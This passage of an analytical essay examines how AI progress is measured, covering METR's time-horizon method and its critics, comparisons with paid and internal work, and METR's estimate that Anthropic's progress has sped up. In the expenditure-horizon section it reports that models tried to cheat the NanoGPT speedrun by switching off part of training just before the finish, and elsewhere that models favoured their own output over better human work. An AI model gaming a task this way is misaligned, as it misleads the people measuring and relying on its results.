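This is a good objection to anyone who takes a 16-hour horizon to mean that a firm can hand over 16-hour jobs. It matters less for the rate of progress, because if the slope of the curve relating success to task length stays the same, the 50% and 80% horizons grow by the same factor. Requiring a higher success rate would also shorten the horizon to a range where METR has more tasks. But METR would have to fit the top of the curve separately, which its current method doesn't do.

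Longer tasks are the more direct solution, though they may not work for long. In March 2026, a METR researcher predicted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the organisation might struggle to create similar software tasks that could measure the best systems through the end of the year. AI agents had already built a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested.

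### Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a short post that accompanied the paper, suggests why tasks that take people longer should also be harder for AI systems. AI agents often seem to have the skills for each step of a task but struggle to put many steps together. A longer task has more steps and so more chances to go wrong.

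If longer tasks were harder only because they left more time for a fatal mistake, and such a mistake were equally likely in every minute of work, a system with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes would have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes. In METR's data, the 80% horizon would be closer to 12 minutes. This suggests that tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty for other reasons.

Human time still predicts AI success well over the whole range of METR's software tasks, but Fithian and Nguyen found that difficulty barely changes with human time between 2 and 30 minutes. They compared METR's approach with two versions that account for this, testing each on tasks it hadn't been fitted to. Both versions predicted success better on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly models from the time of GPT-4.

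In the flat stretch, a system that is just good enough for 2-minute tasks is nearly good enough for 30-minute ones, so a small gain in ability should raise its horizon a lot. Fithian and Nguyen's corrected horizons do jump in this range, but METR's, which are based on a straight line, don't.

Fithian and Nguyen also estimated each system's ability without converting it into time. On a logarithmic chart, the rescaled abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than the corrected horizons were. So METR's chart may be a good guide to ability on its tasks even where the labels in minutes are wrong. This supports the trend somewhat, but it also makes the horizon more like the ECI, because the horizon's steps depend on a statistical model as well as on measured times.

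The relationship may not continue for longer tasks. Fithian and Nguyen point out that it could have another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, beyond the 30 hours that METR's earlier tasks covered. If difficulty barely rose between one week and one month of human work, a small improvement could take AI from week-long tasks to month-long ones.

### Whose working time

People who know a project well can work on it much faster than people who don't. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make a small set of fixes to METR's own software as its maintainers did. AI systems did about as well on these fixes as their horizons predicted, but only when the researchers used the contractors' times to measure the length of each fix.

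If the same ratio held for longer tasks, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of a maintainer's time. A firm that would otherwise hire a contractor can reasonably use the longer figure, but one deciding whether AI can take over work from its experienced staff should use the shorter figure.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises how METR chose and paid the engineers it timed. For the 97 tasks in the middle of the range, METR had 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. It recruited the engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so those who worked slowly earned more.

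The sample is too small and unusual to represent all software engineers. The effect of the pay is less clear, because METR also offered bonuses. On a task that takes four hours on average, an engineer paid $75 an hour would earn another $75 by taking an extra hour, but a $300 bonus by being the fastest to succeed. The bonus therefore gave engineers good reason to hurry only if they thought they had a real chance of winning it.

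METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may rest on a few attempts or on an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026) shows how much errors in these times could matter by including that uncertainty in the calculation and trying several variations.

- The confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR averages only the successful times, which can make a task look easier than it is when many people fail it.
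- A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, in either direction.
- The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The doubling time is stable because an error that affects every task equally cancels out. If all the human times should be 2.3 times as long, a 1-hour horizon becomes 2.3 hours and a 4-hour horizon becomes 9.2 hours, but the second is still two doublings above the first. The trend also doesn't depend on the exact shape of the success curve. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* notes that many other curves give the same exponential growth.

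An error that grows with the length of the task wouldn't cancel out. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, and asked METR for the data. Suppose stronger engineers did get the harder tasks, and ordinary engineers would have needed twice as long on tasks of around 12 hours but the same time on 4-minute tasks. Opus 4.6 would have a horizon of 24 hours. The average doubling time from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 would be 4.1 months instead of 4.7, so progress would have been faster than METR's chart shows.

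Witkin also raises the problem of contamination. Of the 46 groups of tasks METR used from its main collection, Witkin could match 35 to published information about them. Eleven of these had solutions online, and for another ten the tasks themselves were public. Some of the answers may therefore have been in models' training data, but these counts don't show how much that helped the models. If newer models memorize more of their training data, contamination could make the trend steeper as well as raising the horizons.

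### Hours or doublings

METR puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.6 at 719, a gain of 426 minutes. Lewis points out that if we read the minutes as amounts of capability, this one step was larger than all previous AI progress. Hardly anyone who used both models would accept that. Lewis concludes that if we use time horizons at all, it is better to read them logarithmically. On that reading, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was 1.3 doublings, compared with about 6.2 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

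Treating each doubling as an equal step is more plausible, but it rules out one of the most popular conclusions from METR's chart, that capability is growing exponentially. If doublings are equal steps, a horizon that doubles every few months means capability is rising at a steady rate. People who count in doublings to avoid the absurd result about Opus 4.6 can't then count in hours to argue for exponential growth.

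One could argue that hours are the right measure because employers pay for labour by the hour. At $75 an hour, a 293-minute task costs about $370 and a 719-minute task about $900. An AI system that can do the longer task saves the employer nearly two and a half times as much each time. On this view, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was bigger than all the earlier ones, at least in the price of the largest job that AI could do with a 50% success rate.

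The reply is right about the price of a single task. It doesn't show how much work AI can take over, because that also depends on how many tasks of each length there are. An office might have 100 hours of half-hour tasks and 20 hours of 8-hour tasks each week. A rise in the horizon from 15 minutes to an hour brings the half-hour tasks within range, and a rise from 5 hours to 12 brings in the 8-hour tasks. The first rise is only 45 minutes, compared with seven hours for the second, but it brings five times as many hours of the office's work within range.

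The price of a task also doesn't measure how much skill it needs. Eight hours of routine data cleaning may cost as much as eight hours of original research at the same wage. And if an AI succeeds only 50% of the time, the employer has to pay somebody to check the results and redo the failures. If checking a 12-hour task takes three hours, each task still takes an average of nine hours of human work, so the AI saves three hours rather than twelve.

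Hours are useful for questions about cost, as long as we know which tasks an employer has and what it costs to check the work. Doublings are better for questions about capability, because they at least roughly match the ability estimates from METR's tasks. We learn little from hearing that one model's horizon is "five hours longer" than another's unless we know the shorter horizon. An increase from 1 hour to 6 is about two and a half doublings, but an increase from 20 hours to 25 is less than a third of a doubling.

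### Which work the hours describe

METR is open about how its tasks differ from ordinary jobs. Witkin quotes a list of differences from the original paper:

- A program has to be able to mark the result, so tasks rarely call for judgement about what would be best.
- The AI doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone else.
- It seldom has to be economical with a limited resource.
- A single mistake is rarely disastrous.
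- Nothing much changes during the task unless the AI changes it.

Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for 16 features of this kind, which they called "messiness". Systems did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones that took people the same time. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been METR's main result. But success rates rose at a similar pace on both halves, which suggests that messiness lowered the horizon without slowing its growth. The test couldn't include the messiest work, because a program had to mark even the messier tasks. METR's November update adds some tasks that call for judgement.

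A system can also have very different horizons in different fields. Fithian and Nguyen report that when METR tried its method on video-understanding tasks, how long a task took humans hardly predicted whether AI would succeed. Another research team found the same for a broad range of paid work. In those fields, a horizon would be close to meaningless even with accurate timings, because an AI system might fail many one-minute tasks and complete many one-hour ones.

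METR also warns against converting a horizon directly into time saved. To estimate how much faster people work with an AI system, researchers would need much more detailed data, such as screen recordings or logs from programming tools. The gap between test tasks and a company's own work may also be large. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's, compared with about 4 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks.

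## Comparing scores with real work

The most direct way to find out whether a higher score matters is to look at results people already value, such as finished projects and saved hours. A law firm doesn't need a definition of intelligence to care whether its lawyers find fewer errors. If a benchmark measures a useful capability, gains on it should eventually show up in these results.

Checks of this kind are slow and costly because someone has to do the work and an expert has to judge it. New models may come out before the results do. Many things besides capability affect the outcome, including price, company rules and how well people use the tools. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* points out that billions of people still write their own emails, even though most emails take less than an hour to write and the best AI had a time horizon of about an hour. Some of these people may be underusing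 AI, but Epoch AI puts more weight on what the systems still can't do.

### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. The agent gets the same brief and files the freelancer got, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

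In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 240 projects, 2.5% is 6 acceptable results and 41.3% is about 99.

That is a very large practical change in 13 months, and a client can understand it without any theory of measurement scales. But 16 times as many acceptable projects doesn't mean 16 times the capability. Suppose the quality of an agent's work follows a bell curve, and clients accept everything above a fixed line. Then the score goes from 2.5% to 41.3% if average quality rises by about 1.7 standard deviations. An equal rise before that would have taken the score from 0.01% to 2.5%, which hardly anyone would have noticed. Another equal rise would take the score from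 41.3% to about 94%.

The index also leaves out projects that require the freelancer to work in a team or keep consulting the client. Lee notes that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, that goals change, and that colleagues may disagree about whether a finished job is good. An agent that produces a good animation from a complete brief may do much worse when the client doesn't yet know what it should show.

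### Epoch AI's own tasks

Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% against the standard it expects of its employees, although the two models roughly tie on the ECI.

Epoch AI's tasks may happen to suit Claude, and another employer's tasks could favour GPT-6.2, so the tie on the index isn't wrong. But an employer who took it to mean that the two models were interchangeable would have chosen poorly for work like Epoch AI's.

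No model met the employee standard on any task, so a pass-or-fail rule at that level would have left both models tied again, at zero. The 17-point gap appears only because Epoch AI gave partial credit, so even a comparison based on real work depends on the scoring rule. At a lower standard, two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

The written assessments may be more useful to an employer than the averages. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for anyone hoping to make such tests cheaper by having a model mark them.

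### Whether AI makes software developers faster

Grading an AI agent's work shows what it can do alone. But most people use AI as an assistant, and to measure how it affects their work, researchers have to compare the same kind of work done with and without AI.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

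The trial doesn't show that AI slowed down programmers in general, because its participants knew their projects very well, which left them less to gain from help, and they used tools from early 2025. The gap between what participants believed and what the trial measured is the more lasting result, since many claims about AI's usefulness depend on asking people how much it helps them. METR (2026) collects several such figures. Staff surveyed for Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview estimated that their productivity had risen around fourfold, while respondents to METR's own survey estimated a rise of around twofold. Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code because of the model. Both surveys came with warnings about interpretation, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more research.

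In METR's follow-up in February 2026, developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). But METR faced a new difficulty, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the trial probably understated the benefit.

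The change from 19% longer to 18% shorter is in useful units, but it is weak evidence of progress because the intervals for the original developers overlap and the second set of tasks was a biased selection. As AI improves, it gets harder to find people who will work without it, so this check becomes less accurate just when people most want the answer. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions one alternative, automated analysis of coding agents' records. This needs no comparison group, but someone has to estimate how long the work would have taken a person.

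### How much money an agent can usefully spend

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that compares AI with people in dollars. An agent's "expenditure horizon" on a problem is the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more on a smaller budget, and the human would achieve more on a larger one.

Suppose people can make a program 1% faster for every $2,500 of their labour, and an agent's results are as follows.

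| Budget | Agent's improvement | Human's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| $2,000 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| $3,250 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| $5,000 | 1.4% | 2.0% |

The expenditure horizon is $3,250, but a sensible manager would stop the agent after the first $500, because each further 1% costs at least $7,500, three times the human price. The manager would save $2,000, because a person would have needed $2,500 to achieve the same 1% that the agent achieved with $500. METR calls this the cost saving and considers it closer to an agent's economic value than the expenditure horizon is, but harder to estimate.

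METR uses a model based on apple picking to explain why the manager doesn't run the agent again to get another cheap 1%. If an agent can reach only the low apples, few are left for a second run, while a person with a ladder can keep picking at the same pace.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that 82 records had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had a model estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

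METR then gave agents more than $10,000 per run to improve a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but repeated measurements showed that it was noise. GPT-5.5 did improve the record, by about 1%, and Opus 4.8 improved it by about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300, compared with some $250,000 of human effort on the whole contest. The maintainer judged about 70% of the better models' changes good enough to include, but thought most only adjusted settings. According to The Decoder, the models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off part of the training just before the finish.

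The human side of the comparison is uncertain because it depends on two interviews, a model's guesses and an assumed wage. METR expects the ratio between two models' horizons to be more reliable than the dollar amounts. The agents' set-up was also inefficient, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs. But METR doubts a cheaper set-up would change the horizons much.

Dollars have a true zero, so one expenditure horizon can be twice another, at least for what a buyer would pay on this problem. But a ratio can't measure the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, because GPT-5's horizon was zero. There would also be no horizon if agents became cheaper than people at every budget, because the curves would never cross.

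### Work that needs judgement

The quality of a research idea is harder to measure than the length of a training run. METR's November 2026 update to its time horizons included some tasks where quality is hard to measure. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers rated the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The reported results on evaluation design seem mixed. Newsroom America, summarising a story in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

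Both results can be true if a design can meet the bar without being one that METR's researchers would use. A researcher might think a design competent and still have no reason to run it. A reader would conclude from the first result alone that models had made no progress on this task, and from the second alone that they could now do it.

The ratings improved within a year, but they are ordinal, so we can't tell from them whether going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is a larger step than going from "borderline above" to "useful". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. Experts' time is expensive, so there are few ratings, and the experts' standards may rise as they get used to better models.

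OpenAI's researchers give a similar account of where ideas come from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the pretraining staff credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, some of them said they had worked out ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Researchers working on later training stages and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

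### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

AI companies are well placed to compare benchmarks with real work because their staff give agents thousands of real tasks. In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam used their figures to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he gives 80% horizons on real work of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He puts the horizons implied by benchmarks at 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and finds that the gap is growing.

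Those multiples imply benchmark horizons of about 9 hours for OpenAI's models and 6 for Google's. Naam estimated these horizons from ECI scores, using the rule of thumb that 5 points equal one doubling of the horizon; METR did not measure them. METR did measure an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's internal figure and 27 times Google's. Mythos Preview is an older model, so the fair multiples may be higher, but part of Naam's gap comes from the conversion.

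The two sets of hours may also be for different people. METR's hours are for people new to a project, such as the contractors who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of its software. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the code, its 16 minutes would become 80 minutes to almost 5 hours for a contractor, and most or all of the gap to Mythos Preview would disappear. Naam accepts that familiarity could explain a factor of up to ten, but replies that the gaps are larger.

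OpenAI's own figures are estimates too. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and that OpenAI left out tasks with an unclear outcome. If 40 tasks in 100 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, this method gives a success rate of 50%, although the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours.

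In November, OpenAI published an update under the same main title, with success rates for agents working on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of 4 to 8 hours. We can estimate rough horizons from these rates by treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and drawing the type of curve METR uses through the two points for each month.

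| Horizon on OpenAI's internal work | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 80% row supports Naam because it gives the same 16 minutes for October and the horizon hardly grew. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than in METR's chart. The same data therefore support both "the gap is growing quickly" and "real work is improving at nearly the benchmark rate", depending on the success rate chosen. The 50% row is safer because the 80% horizons, 13 and 16 minutes, are far shorter than the tasks of 2 hours or more used in the calculation.

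Neither row shows how much of the growth came from better models. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Suppose researchers delegate only these two kinds of task. If monitoring rises from a fifth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 52% even if the agents don't improve. The success rate can also fall without the agents getting worse, if researchers come to trust them and give them harder tasks.

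Other categories were just as uneven. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that work that looked finished sometimes contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

The evidence for Google is more limited because Naam's figure covers a single period. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. But staff delegated only 11.9% of code changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April, and people still had to edit about 88% of changes. A headline about the 75% figure would give a very different impression of AI's independence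 from one about the 11.9% figure.

A large gap between two kinds of work would be unsurprising in any case. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web page were about 50 times shorter than in other fields, yet doubled at a similar rate, about two years behind. METR now expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several factors of ten. Naam is right that nobody should read METR's hours as the length of job that an AI company can safely hand over. The comparison is much weaker evidence that METR's trend is wrong, because the two measures use different tasks, measure time differently and judge success differently.

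### Solved open problems

Open problems in mathematics can be used to test AI models, and developers can't train a model on the answers because nobody knows them. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so its correctness doesn't depend on a judge's taste.

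A result like this refutes the claim that AI could not contribute to a proof of that importance, and no dispute about link functions or scaffolds can change that. Its date also shows when a system first made such a contribution.

If one company's model proves a famous conjecture and another company's model doesn't, the proof doesn't show how far apart the two models are. The second may be much weaker, or it may have had a smaller budget or a less suitable human partner, or it may never have been tried on the problem. Developers announce successes and rarely list failures, so outsiders can't work out a success rate. METR makes the same complaint about reports of AI improving algorithms.

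The age of a problem is also a poor measure of the size of the advance, because it depends on how many people tried to solve it and whether the right tools existed. The length of the proof is a poor measure too. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, but this didn't change how hard the theorem had been to prove the first time.

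Each problem also stops being a clean test for new models once its proof is published, because they may have seen the proof in training. A developer could still give the same problem, partner and budget to stored models from before the proof and see which of them also succeed. Doing this with dozens of problems, and recording every failure, would produce a success rate, which would again raise the usual questions about scales.

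### When scores and outcomes disagree

A benchmark score can double while the work it is supposed to predict hardly changes. Calculating how much the work could have changed helps in deciding whether to reject the score. If writing code takes 30% of the time on a project and AI makes that part ten times faster, the project takes 27% less time. If a much better model makes coding a hundred times faster, another tenfold improvement, the total saving rises only to 29.7%. OpenAI expects the same effect in its own research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of people's effort.

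A small direct test can distinguish between the explanations. The law firm could run the old and new models on 100 of its past contracts, using the same set-up, and have lawyers mark the results without knowing which model produced them. If the new model does no better, its benchmark gain doesn't carry over to this work, either because the questions leaked or because the benchmark tests something else. If it does much better but the firm still saves no time, the cause lies in the firm, where lawyers may be reading every contract in full anyway.

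Outcomes can also improve when scores don't. The benchmark may have saturated, or the firm may have bought better software or learned to write clearer instructions. Running the old model in the new software would show how much of the gain comes from the new model.

Whether a test score or a result at work should count for more depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model will save a firm money, the firm's own costs are better evidence than any benchmark. If the claim is that the model is better at finding missing clauses, a sound test of that skill is better evidence than the firm's profits, which also depend on wages, clients and interest rates. For the claim that AI in general has improved a lot, one firm's experience is a small sample. A disagreement between scores and outcomes is then a reason to say which kinds of work improved and by how much.

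## A worked judgement: has AI progress sped up?

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as before. The claim compares two gains on a combined index and uses data from Anthropic itself, so most of the difficulties in measuring AI progress apply to it.

News stories often shortened the finding. Chan and Huamani begin *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* by reporting that Anthropic is developing its systems roughly twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's own conclusion, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is narrower. It covers only "well-specified tasks" and compares the current pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

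### How METR studied Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half METR researchers working full-time. The researchers held about 15 interviews and saw Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

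The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that the AECI combines internal and external benchmarks. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR is less certain overall than that interval suggests, and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Quoting "1.9, between 1.3 and 3" therefore combines a measured trend with a judgement that also draws on interviews and other internal evidence.

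Some of the models in the data are not public. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. An earlier Anthropic document on its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

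Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it warns that the public must rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. It adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the matter.

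### Whether the index supports "twice as fast"

"Twice as fast" compares two gains, so it needs a scale with equal steps. The AECI uses the same kind of statistical model as the ECI, and nobody has shown that the AECI's steps are equal.

Only a large distortion in the scale could remove the whole apparent speed-up. To bring the ratio down from 1.9 to 1, each point gained since October 2025 would have to represent only 53% as much capability as each point gained before. A moderate distortion could remove about half of the speed-up. If the scale overstates recent gains by a third, for example, the ratio falls to about 1.4.

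METR also expresses the result in time, saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before. A year is a proper unit, but this comparison depends just as much on the scale having equal steps, because it treats a gain high on the scale as equal to a gain lower down.

### Which models and dates to compare

The estimate depends on how the analysis is done. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

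METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the company's own trend is the better guide.

A company that overtakes its rivals will also speed up more than the field does. Suppose every developer had been gaining 14 points a year, and Anthropic's best model was 5 points behind the leader in October 2025. A year later, Anthropic leads with a score 19 points above the old leader's. Anthropic has gained 24 points, 1.7 times its old rate, but AI as a whole has progressed at only 1.4 times the old rate, because the best score in the field has risen by 19 points.

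Outsiders can make a rough version of the comparison with Epoch AI's scores for public models. The table shows how the best score changed from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 Pro, and then to GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Period | Best public score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to October 2025 | 126.6 to 150.3 | 15 |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 150.3 to 158.6 | 20 |

The second rate is about 1.4 times the first, the same as METR's figure for all developers. But the middle score has a confidence interval of 148.9 to 152.5, and an error there affects both gains. The ratio would be 1.7 at the low end of that interval and 0.9, a slight slowdown, at the high end. The second period also lasts only five months. These scores are consistent with a moderate speed-up but aren't enough to establish it.

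A single jump could also look like a faster rate. If progress is a steady 14 points a year, one extra jump of 10 points raises that year's gain to 24, or 1.7 times the old rate, and the next year's gain is 14 again. In a commentary on METR's report, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could show a step up at Claude Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster climb. They are good evidence against a single jump, but there are only a few of them, and they cover only a few months.

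A sound comparison that includes unreleased models also uses the same kind of date for every model. Suppose progress is steady and companies release each model three months after training ends. If an analyst dated old models by release and new ones by the end of training, 15 months of progress would appear to have taken only 12, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.25.

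### Training for the tests

The AECI covers mainly tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Developers can train models heavily on such tasks because they are easy to grade. METR therefore lists the focus on verifiable tasks as one reason the index may have overestimated the acceleration.

Suppose half of the work people want from AI is well specified and half is open-ended, and AI used to improve equally fast at both. If progress has sped up only on the well-specified half, by a factor of 1.9, then average progress is 1.45 times as fast as before. Someone who cares mostly about open-ended work might see no change.

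Passing a test can also overstate how useful the work is. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified. This is a serious objection to reading a score as a share of finished work, but a weaker one to the claim that progress has sped up. If half of the passing changes were useless in both periods, the ratio between the two gains would stay the same. The objection would undermine the claim only if the useless share had grown.

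New benchmarks are another possible cause, as they were in the dispute over the apparent speed-up of 2024. Anthropic may have added harder programming tasks to its index around October 2025. The best check would be to refit the index using only benchmarks that cover both periods. Internal benchmarks are less likely to leak onto the internet, but outsiders can't inspect them, although METR did see sample tasks and model answers.

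METR also gives two reasons why 1.9 might be too low. Growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and some of the growth rates METR saw had risen further in recent months.

### Evidence beyond the index

Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

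The polls and the index could both be right. Suppose people's work takes up half the time needed to improve a model, and waiting for experiments to run takes up the other half. If AI makes people's work 12 times as fast but doesn't shorten the wait, the whole process becomes about 1.85 times as fast. The overall speedup depends on the real split, which nobody has published.

Thomas Kwa relies on code output rather than opinions. He argues in METR's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise in code merged at Anthropic implies that coding agents alone more than double an individual researcher's output. This estimate is again for individuals, not the whole company.

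Revenue is a more independent check. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that Anthropic's revenue grew in the first three months of 2026 at a rate that would multiply it by 81 in a year, compared with a longer-term trend of about 10 times a year. That is 6.3 doublings a year against 3.3, again a ratio of 1.9. The match is probably a coincidence. Revenue also depends on prices and on customers switching from competitors, and Todd notes that Anthropic had been taking market share from OpenAI.

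In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports a steep acceleration in 2026 on a different measure, how well the company's models predict text. This makes it less likely that the AECI's design explains all of METR's result. Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, according to Zvi, who doubts it.

Naam used success rates on OpenAI's internal work against METR's time horizons, but these rates don't settle the question either, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to AI. Most measures of real work indicate that AI has become more useful, but none independently confirms a factor of 1.9.

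### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. In its full analysis, METR estimated separately how much came from compute, data and better algorithms.

The claim is consistent with growing compute. Suppose the compute used to train each new generation triples every year, and each tripling adds about the same number of points. Compute then adds about as many points in the second year as in the first, so it can't explain why the second year's gain was larger. To explain that, compute would have to grow faster in the second year.

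Outsiders can't repeat this analysis because the compute figures behind it are not public. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports a later disclosure that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and many with far fewer. This fits METR's conclusion, but a single upper limit doesn't show how fast compute was growing. METR's conclusion also covers only training compute, so more computing power for experiments or for running AI agents could still have contributed to any speed-up.

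METR guesses that AI itself accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls that figure very uncertain. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, it alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. OpenAI, by contrast, attributes its own speed-up mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. The two companies may differ, or people may not yet be able to separate these causes reliably.

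### How people responded

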